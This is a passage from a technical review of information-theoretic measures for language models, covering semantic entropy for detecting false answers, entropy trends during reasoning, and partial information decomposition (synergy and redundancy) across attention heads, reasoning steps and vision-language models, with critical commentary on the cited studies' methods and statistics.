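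A longer text may contain many claims of which only one is false, so *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores one claim at a time. It samples 25 responses to the same prompt, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy of their distribution across the three groups.

Besides AUROC, researchers measure a model's accuracy on the questions it still answers after declining those with the highest entropy. For example, if a model would get 70 of 100 questions right and declines 20, of which it would have got 15 wrong, it gets 65 of the remaining 80 right, or 81%. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) averages this accuracy over all possible entropy cut-offs.

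Semantic entropy's ability to detect false answers depends on the test. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), it reached an AUROC of only 0.595, close to guessing. Checks modelled on SelfCheckGPT, which also compare sampled answers, reached 0.579. BEACON's own detector, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other features, reached 0.825, though this was its best run and was reported by the researchers who designed it. The low result for semantic entropy alone still shows that it can fail badly outside the conditions it suits.

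The entropy of a model's sampled answers fails as an error signal mainly when the model is consistently wrong. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives an example in which a model names the capital of Canada as Toronto twice, Montreal once and Vancouver once. The entropy is 1.04 nats, which correctly signals a likely error. If the model had said Toronto all four times, the entropy would have been 0, the same as for a model that always gives the right answer, Ottawa. More samples wouldn't help, because the model's answers contain no sign of the mistake.

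Semantic entropy also measures uncertainty over the question as a whole, so every answer in the 6, 3 and 1 split gets the same score of 0.90, whichever group is right. A question with many valid answers, such as a request for any prime number, can have high entropy even when every answer is correct. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* notes that small changes to the model can shift the probabilities considerably, which makes the entropy uncertain too.

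Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one answer, before counting the comparisons between them. Reading the model's activations could take less compute, but some methods that do this still need the samples. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), for example, combines each token's activation with semantic probability, the share of sampled answers in the same group. A detector could in principle learn to estimate semantic entropy from the activations for a single answer, but even one that did this perfectly would miss mistakes the model makes consistently.

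### When certainty grows in the right direction

Researchers also track entropy while a model reasons, for example to stop it once its uncertainty levels off. The relevant quantity is the entropy of the final answer given the reasoning so far. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) examines when a fall in this entropy means that the model is getting closer to the correct answer.

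A drop in the entropy of a model's answer distribution does not guarantee that the model is closer to the correct answer. Suppose a model gives two possible answers, one of them correct, a probability of 0.5 each, for an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the next step of its reasoning raises either answer's probability to 0.9, the entropy drops to 0.33. The surprisal of the correct answer, −ln of its probability, falls from 0.69 to 0.11 if the correct answer became more likely, but rises to 2.30 if the wrong one did.

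Their assumption is that, among the steps that reduce the entropy, the surprisal of the correct answer falls on average:

E[Δₖ | δₖ > 0] ≥ εₖ > 0

Here δₖ is the reduction in entropy at step k, Δₖ is the reduction in the correct answer's surprisal, and εₖ is a positive number. Individual steps can still make the correct answer less likely, and the assumption does not apply to steps that leave the entropy unchanged or raise it.

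Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues explain how training could make this assumption true. Early steps in human reasoning usually narrow down the conclusion, and the researchers prove that a model that imitates such text closely enough will also write steps that carry information about its own answer. But nothing in pretraining ties that answer to the truth. Fine-tuning on worked solutions links the two because the solutions end in correct answers, and reinforcement learning can strengthen the link by rewarding correct answers. The researchers don't prove that either kind of training makes the assumption true.

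Testing it directly would require too much computation, so they used a simpler check on 16 models and four sets of questions. At several points in each reasoning trace, they sampled continuations to estimate the entropy of the answer and the surprisal of the correct one, then computed the correlation between the two along the trace. A positive correlation means entropy and surprisal tend to fall together. The table gives average correlations for four models before and after instruction tuning. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, ARC has science questions, and MATH has harder competition problems.

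| Model | GSM8K | ARC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.34 → 0.67 | −0.10 → 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 → 0.87 | 0.70 → 0.85 | 0.29 → 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 → 0.64 | −0.10 → 0.79 | −0.62 → 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 → 0.76 | −0.03 → 0.71 | −0.39 → 0.49 |

Six models appear in both base and tuned versions, and tuning raised the correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. A separate experiment tested this directly by fine-tuning a model, and the correlation rose again. The Qwen base models already had high correlations on GSM8K, which makes them exceptions to the idea that pretraining alone isn't enough to produce one. They may have seen worked solutions during pretraining, as Huang and colleagues suspected of earlier Qwen models.

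Answer format could also explain the effect of tuning. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues treat all unreadable answers as one "null" answer. If a base model's continuations increasingly end without a readable answer, the entropy falls while the correct answer becomes less likely, which produces a negative correlation. Tuning teaches models to state their answers clearly, so it could raise the correlation without improving the reasoning. Xuyang and colleagues' experience with code models suggests that the effect of format could be large.

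The evidence for reinforcement learning is weaker. The main results include only one model with that label, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and it doesn't have the highest correlation on any of the four sets. Its correlation on MATH, −0.77, is the lowest of all 16 models. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute failures on MATH to problems that are too hard for the model. Unfinished answers might also explain this result, because reasoning models write long traces and the experiments limited their length.

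On GSM8K, the entropy distinguished correct traces from incorrect ones well before the final answer. This use is limited to questions with a definite answer, and sampling continuations at many points takes a lot of compute. A user also cannot check the correlation on a new question, because computing it requires the correct answer. It is still an open question whether changing the entropy would improve the reasoning.

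### Compared with the internal measures

The correlation between bits per character and capability is stronger than those for most internal measures:

| Measure | Tested by | Models | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per character | Huang and colleagues | at most 19 | −0.93 |
| Expressivity / complexity | Conklin and colleagues | 47 | 0.52 |
| Preference information | Conklin and colleagues | 47 | 0.76 |
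| Word loops in reasoning | Kapulkin and Kershaw | 48 | −0.44 |

The first figure is a linear correlation, the others are rank correlations, and they come from different models and benchmarks. Huang and colleagues also chose text that matched the ability being tested, while Conklin and colleagues used general web text for the ratio of expressivity to complexity. A fair comparison would compute all the measures for the same models, with and without post-training.

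Model size could affect both kinds of measure. *Compression Hacking* (2025) reports that one measure of how compressed a model's activations are had a rank correlation with capability of 0.445 across all models, but between 0.83 and 1.00 within families. The measure also had a correlation of 0.935 with size, so within a family it may mostly reflect model size. Zeng and colleagues' experiment shows that perplexity can behave differently when size is fixed, and internal measures would need to be tested at a fixed size too.

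The published AUROCs don't show whether outputs or activations are better for detecting false answers. Semantic entropy's 0.595 is lower than most figures for the attention-based detectors, but it comes from different questions, models and labels. In Bazarova and colleagues' main comparison, semantic entropy was calculated from only five sampled answers. Unlike most attention-based detectors, it needs no labelled examples. It also needs no access to the model's layers, so it can be used with commercial models that return only text.

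## Synergy between parts of a network

A model's outputs show how well it predicts text and how uncertain it is, but not how its parts combine to produce an answer. Two attention heads might carry the same information, or each might carry a piece that is useless without the other. Partial information decomposition distinguishes these cases. Researchers have applied it to attention heads, the steps of written reasoning, and models that combine images with text.

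### Two ways to carry one bit

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Given only X₁ or only X₂, Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each alone carries 0 bits of information about Y. Together they carry 1 bit, all of it synergy.

Now suppose that X₁, X₂ and Y are three copies of one fair bit. Either source gives the whole bit and the other adds nothing, so the sources carry one bit of pure redundancy about Y. Redundant information survives the loss of one source, but the synergistic information in the exclusive-or is lost if either input is missing.

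An older measure, co-information, tries to separate the two cases by subtraction:

I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) − I(X₁,X₂;Y)

This gives −1 for the exclusive-or and 1 for the copies. But if Y contains one bit of each kind, they cancel and the result is 0. With more variables, even the sign becomes unreliable. *Partial Information Decomposition*, part of the documentation for the Python library dit, gives a co-information of 1 both for four copies of a bit and for four bits whose sum is always even.

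Williams and Beer proposed a way round this in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). They split the joint information into redundancy R, the unique information U₁ and U₂ of each source, and synergy S:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

These four parts are called atoms. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) gives an example with three kinds of atom. The target is three fair bits, a, b and c. One source holds a, b and the exclusive-or of c with a random bit n. The other source holds b and n. Bit a is unique to the first source, b is redundant, and c is synergistic because recovering it requires both sources.

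### Why the definitions compete

The equations alone do not determine the redundancy R or the synergy S, because there are three equations and four unknowns. In the example, the sources carry 2 bits and 1 bit separately and 3 bits together. These values are consistent with R = 1 and S = 1, but also with R = 0 and S = 0. Researchers therefore have to add a definition of one of the atoms.

Williams and Beer defined redundancy. For each value of the target, they take the smaller of the amounts that the two sources reveal about that value, then average over the values. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a common and simpler rule, which takes the smaller of the two mutual informations:

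R = min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}

Both rules have the odd consequence that sources with nothing in common can count as redundant. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let Y be the pair of them. Each source carries 1 bit about Y, so both rules give 1 bit of redundancy. The equations then leave no unique information and 1 bit of synergy, although the sources don't interact.

Other researchers avoid this result by defining unique information instead. They consider every joint distribution that keeps each source's relationship with the target, and define a source's unique information as the least information about the target that it adds to the other source. For the pair of bits, each source has 1 bit of unique information, and there is no redundancy or synergy.

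The identity axiom generalizes this requirement by stating that the redundancy of two sources about the pair they form must equal the mutual information between them. But Rauh and colleagues proved in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) that no definition of redundancy can satisfy both this axiom and Williams and Beer's axioms while keeping every atom non-negative.

A case with three sources shows the conflict. Take two independent fair bits and their exclusive-or as the sources, and let the target be all three together. The target has only 2 bits of entropy. Each source shares 1 bit with the other two taken together, so the identity axiom requires three separate bits of redundancy. Because the atoms must sum to 2 bits, another atom must be −1 bit. Every definition must therefore give up one of the requirements, and Riedl and Rosas conclude that none is preferable for all purposes.

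The number of atoms also grows quickly with the number of sources. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) counts 18 for three sources, and Riedl and Rosas call the full decomposition intractable for six or more. A language model can have over a thousand attention heads, so researchers usually analyse them in pairs.

### Adding time

A model's internal state changes with every token it writes. Integrated information decomposition, developed by Mediano and colleagues, can track this change by measuring how much information the present states of two units carry about their joint state one step later. At each of the two steps, the information can be redundant, unique to the first unit, unique to the second, or synergistic, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, called atoms.

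The two atoms that matter most here are persistent redundancy and persistent synergy. If both units hold the same random bit and never change, they have one bit of persistent redundancy. If both units take new random values at every step but either always match or always differ, they have one bit of persistent synergy. In that case, one unit's value doesn't help predict anything about the next step, but the two values together show whether the units will match.

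The name resembles that of integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's account of consciousness. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts, acting as a whole, affect one another more than they would if the system were cut in two. Φ denotes this quantity.

Φ depends on a system's physical causes and effects, not on how well the system performs, so a high Φ would not be evidence that a language model is capable. According to the theory, a network without feedback has a Φ of zero even if its outputs exactly match those of a network with feedback. Integrated information decomposition, by contrast, measures statistical relationships between recorded numbers, so finding synergy in a language model is not evidence that the model is conscious.

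### From the brain to attention heads

In 2022, Luppi and colleagues used persistent synergy and redundancy to compare regions of the human brain. According to the summary in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026), redundancy dominated in regions that handle sensation and movement, and synergy was highest in networks associated with complex thought, which Luppi and colleagues called a synergistic core. Humans also had significantly more synergy than other primates.

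Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues looked for a similar core in language models. They used 60 prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another. For each prompt, the model generated 100 tokens. Each attention head outputs a vector at every token, and the researchers recorded only the vector's length, which gave them a series of 100 numbers per head for each prompt.

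They computed persistent synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads (523,776 pairs in a model with 1,024 heads) and averaged each measure over the prompts. For each head, they then averaged each measure over all the pairs that include it. They ranked the heads from lowest to highest on each measure and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. In a model with 100 heads, a head that ranks 90th for synergy and 20th for redundancy scores 70.

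In models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, the middle layers had the highest scores and the early and late layers the lowest. DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, had the same pattern. It sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and the researchers analysed these instead of its heads.

The pattern was absent in Pythia-1B at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it. But training changes many things in a network, and this experiment followed only one model.

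Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues built two graphs, using the synergy of each pair as the edge strength in one and its redundancy in the other. The synergy graph had higher global efficiency, meaning shorter routes between its nodes. The redundancy graph was more modular, meaning it divided more clearly into groups. This is another resemblance to the brain, where Luppi and colleagues had found the same contrast.

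These scores cannot measure a model's overall capability, because they are differences between ranks. Such differences always add up to zero, so every model has some heads that count as synergistic, however little synergy there is. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did not test whether models with more total synergy do better on benchmarks.

### What the pairwise scores can miss or invent

A pairwise analysis misses synergy that needs three or more heads. Suppose three heads take random values at each step, except that their sum always stays even or always stays odd. The three values together predict whether the next sum is even or odd, but every pair has zero synergy. Riedl and Rosas note that the results therefore describe only pairwise interactions.

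Reducing a head's output to its length also loses information. Suppose a head writes one vector for "yes" and the opposite vector for "no". Both vectors have the same length, so the recorded series is constant and the head appears to carry no information. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. They also left out the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that hold a large share of a transformer's parameters and may store facts.

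The method can also give positive synergy where there is no interaction. Suppose two units each hold an independent random bit that never changes, and neither unit affects the other. Solving the equations for the 16 atoms with the minimum rule gives 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy, and four other atoms are −1 bit each, which balances the total. This is the same problem as in the earlier example of two independent bits, now in a system measured over time.

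Heads with steady, unrelated activity could therefore score as highly synergistic. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give Williams and Beer's rule in their methods section, while Riedl and Rosas describe the same analysis as using the minimum rule (Rosas worked on both papers), but the two rules agree in this example, so the risk applies either way. A useful control would pair one head's series from one prompt with another head's series from a different prompt, which would keep each head's steadiness and remove any interaction. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no such control.

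### Damaging and retraining the core

The same paper reports interventions, which provide stronger evidence that these heads matter. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off heads one after another and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The original and altered models were given the same text, so an early difference could not build up into a larger one. Switching off the most synergistic heads first changed the probabilities more than switching off heads in random order.

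Another experiment added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition problems. As expected if synergy is fragile, accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter and least when it was in the most redundant quarter.

Layer position could explain the results just as well. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, which other evidence also links to useful representations, while a random selection draws heads from all layers. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing the most and least synergistic heads within the same layers. The effect of noise also depends on the size of a head's weights, which may vary with depth.

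Removing whole layers gives a different result. The models that Gardinazzi and colleagues pruned performed much better without layers just after the middle than without early ones. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that middle layers seem unnecessary when benchmarks don't require a model to combine information. This may partly explain the difference, but removing a layer also removes its multilayer perceptron, so the experiments test different things.

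Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics while updating only the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half of its attention heads. They ran each version five times with reinforcement learning and reported the best checkpoint from the later part of each run.

Training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. Its advantage, measured as Hedges' g, was about 1.4 over random heads and about 5.0 over redundant heads. Hedges' g divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual runs and corrects for small samples.

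With five runs in each group, a g of 1.4 is only just significant (p is about 0.04), and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 2.8. A large g can also correspond to a small gain in accuracy. If the runs had a standard deviation of half a percentage point, a g of 1.4 would mean a gain of less than one percentage point, and a g of 5.0 would mean a gain of less than three.

The two values also suggest that training random heads worked nearly as well as training synergistic ones. If the spread was similar in all three groups, the random half performed much closer to the synergistic half than to the redundant half. A random half includes about half of the most synergistic heads, and training those may be enough to get a similar result. Like the noise experiment, this comparison lacks a group of heads chosen only for being in the middle layers.

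Under supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, which they expect any part of the network can do. But they used different data sets for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the training method is not the only difference. The comparison also uses only one model, which has 1.5 billion parameters and already specialised in mathematics.

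### Emergence as synergy

Riedl and Rosas argue for using information decomposition to decide when a system counts as more than the sum of its parts. They call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about an outcome relevant to its task. This sense of emergence differs from the "emergent abilities" of language models, which appear suddenly as models grow and can be artefacts of how researchers score tests.

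They describe three tests. One computes the synergy of each pair of parts about the pair's own future. Another takes a feature V of the whole system and checks whether V holds unique information about the future that the parts do not provide. The third is easier to compute:

Ψ = I(Vₜ;Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ;Vₜ₊₁)

Here Xₖ is the state of part k, and a positive Ψ indicates emergence. For two random units that either always match or always differ, let V be whether they match. V predicts its own future perfectly, while neither unit alone predicts it at all, so Ψ is 1. If the parts are instead two copies of an unchanging bit and V is that bit, each copy predicts V fully, so Ψ is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Redundancy can therefore make Ψ negative even in a system that also contains synergy.

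A precise criterion improves on loose talk of emergence, but the result still depends on the researcher's choices. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine the parts, the target, the timescale or the definition of redundancy. For example, with the minimum rule for redundancy, the pairwise test would find synergy in two steady units that do not interact, while a definition based on unique information would find none.

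Riedl and Rosas also describe an experiment with groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent proposed a number, and the group's numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The groups had significant synergy, based on checks that included one for steadiness over time. But neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success. Groups did better when they had both, which means that the agents took different roles while pursuing the same goal.

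The criterion becomes very broad when Riedl and Rosas apply it to people working with an AI system. In one study, people improved on questions that the system could not answer by itself, and Riedl and Rosas interpret this as synergy. They count it as synergy even if the system only prompted a person to recall something, because the knowledge did not appear in the answers the person gave alone. By that standard, a useful reminder to check one's work would also qualify.

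The paper offers several conjectures about capability. One concerns grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new data long after memorising its training data. Riedl and Rosas predict that redundancy dominates during memorisation and that synergy rises when performance on new data improves. They also expect models to fail on questions that require combining separate facts. For example, a model asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away may suggest walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to get there. These predictions are testable but have little direct evidence so far.

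### Repetition in written reasoning

Halder and colleagues use the decomposition to find reasoning steps that only repeat earlier ones. The sources are the current step and all the text before it, and the target is the final answer. Their index is positive when redundancy outweighs both the step's unique information and its synergy with the earlier text:

index = R − η × max(U, S)

U is the unique information in the current step, and η is a constant of at least 1.

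A single trace has no probability distribution, so Halder and colleagues create one. They ask a language model for up to 50 versions of each problem and its solution, with different numbers but the same steps. A sentence encoder turns the text into vectors, and they sort the vectors for the earlier text, the current step and the answer into ten clusters each. Fifty versions leave most of the 1,000 possible combinations of clusters empty, so the estimates are probably rough.

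The number of clusters can change a step's label, although Halder and colleagues describe the overall trends as stable and the order of the atoms does stay the same. In the published values for one problem, with η at 1.25 and ten clusters, the fifth step has an R of 0.628 and a U of 0.382, so the index is 0.15 and the step counts as repetitive. With 20 clusters, R is 0.699 and U is 0.565, so the index falls just below zero and the step no longer counts as repetitive.

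The PRMBench benchmark labels some steps as redundant. The index identified redundant steps with 61.9% accuracy, compared with 51.6% for vector similarity and 48.4% for an earlier information measure.

Halder and colleagues then counted the repetitive steps in each trace and compared the count with the trace's length. For three models, the rank correlation was between 0.73 and 0.95 on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. But longer traces usually have more steps, so they have more chances to include a repetitive one. Halder and colleagues also averaged the traces in groups of similar length, which removes much of the scatter. The share of steps that are repetitive would have been more informative than the count.

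The index was also useful for choosing training data. When Halder and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on less repetitive traces, it wrote shorter solutions with about the same accuracy. Choosing the shorter traces might work as well. The index is a weak measure of reliability, because a step can add new information about the model's final answer even if that answer is wrong.

### Synergy and accuracy across models

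The best evidence linking synergy to capability across models comes from Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, 2026). They studied 26 models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The sources are the image and the text, and the target is the model's own prediction, so the calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answers. To find out what each source contributes alone, they replaced the other with random noise of a similar size.

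The table gives rank correlations with accuracy across the 26 models. Co-information is redundancy minus synergy, so a negative correlation means that accuracy rises with synergy.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Synergy | Co-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | general visual reasoning | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| POPE | hallucinated objects | 0.74 | −0.70 |
| Reefknot | hallucination | 0.36 | −0.35 |
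| PMC-VQA | medical knowledge | 0.43 | −0.59 |

All the correlations are significant except the two for Reefknot. The result for POPE connects synergy with reliability, since POPE tests whether models claim to see things that aren't there. The result for Reefknot is similar but too weak to confirm the connection.

Co-information, an older measure, predicts accuracy about as well as synergy on three of the benchmarks and better on PMC-VQA. Redundancy was small in all these models, so subtracting it from synergy changes little. For predicting accuracy, the decomposition therefore adds almost nothing here to co-information, which doesn't require choosing between rival definitions.

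Synergy in this setting mainly reflects whether a model uses the image. When Xiu and colleagues removed the images, models with more synergy lost more accuracy, with correlations of 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE. This supports their interpretation of the measure, but they describe their findings as correlational, and the result doesn't show that raising synergy would make a model more accurate. A model that confidently misread every image would also have high synergy.

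Synergy between image and text also peaks later than synergy between heads. It emerged in the middle to late layers and rose sharply in the last one, whereas Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found mostly redundancy between heads in late layers. The findings are compatible because whether a layer is synergistic depends on which sources and targets are measured, and these differed.

Model size could explain part of the link between synergy and accuracy, since the models ranged from 0.5 to 90 billion parameters and the correlations do not control for size. Xiu and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within five families. Across the ten steps from one size to the next, accuracy tended to rise more when synergy rose more (rank correlation of about 0.65, calculated from their published figures). The exceptions include Qwen2.5-VL, whose accuracy rose by 1.3 points between its 3-billion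 and 7-billion-parameter versions while its synergy fell.
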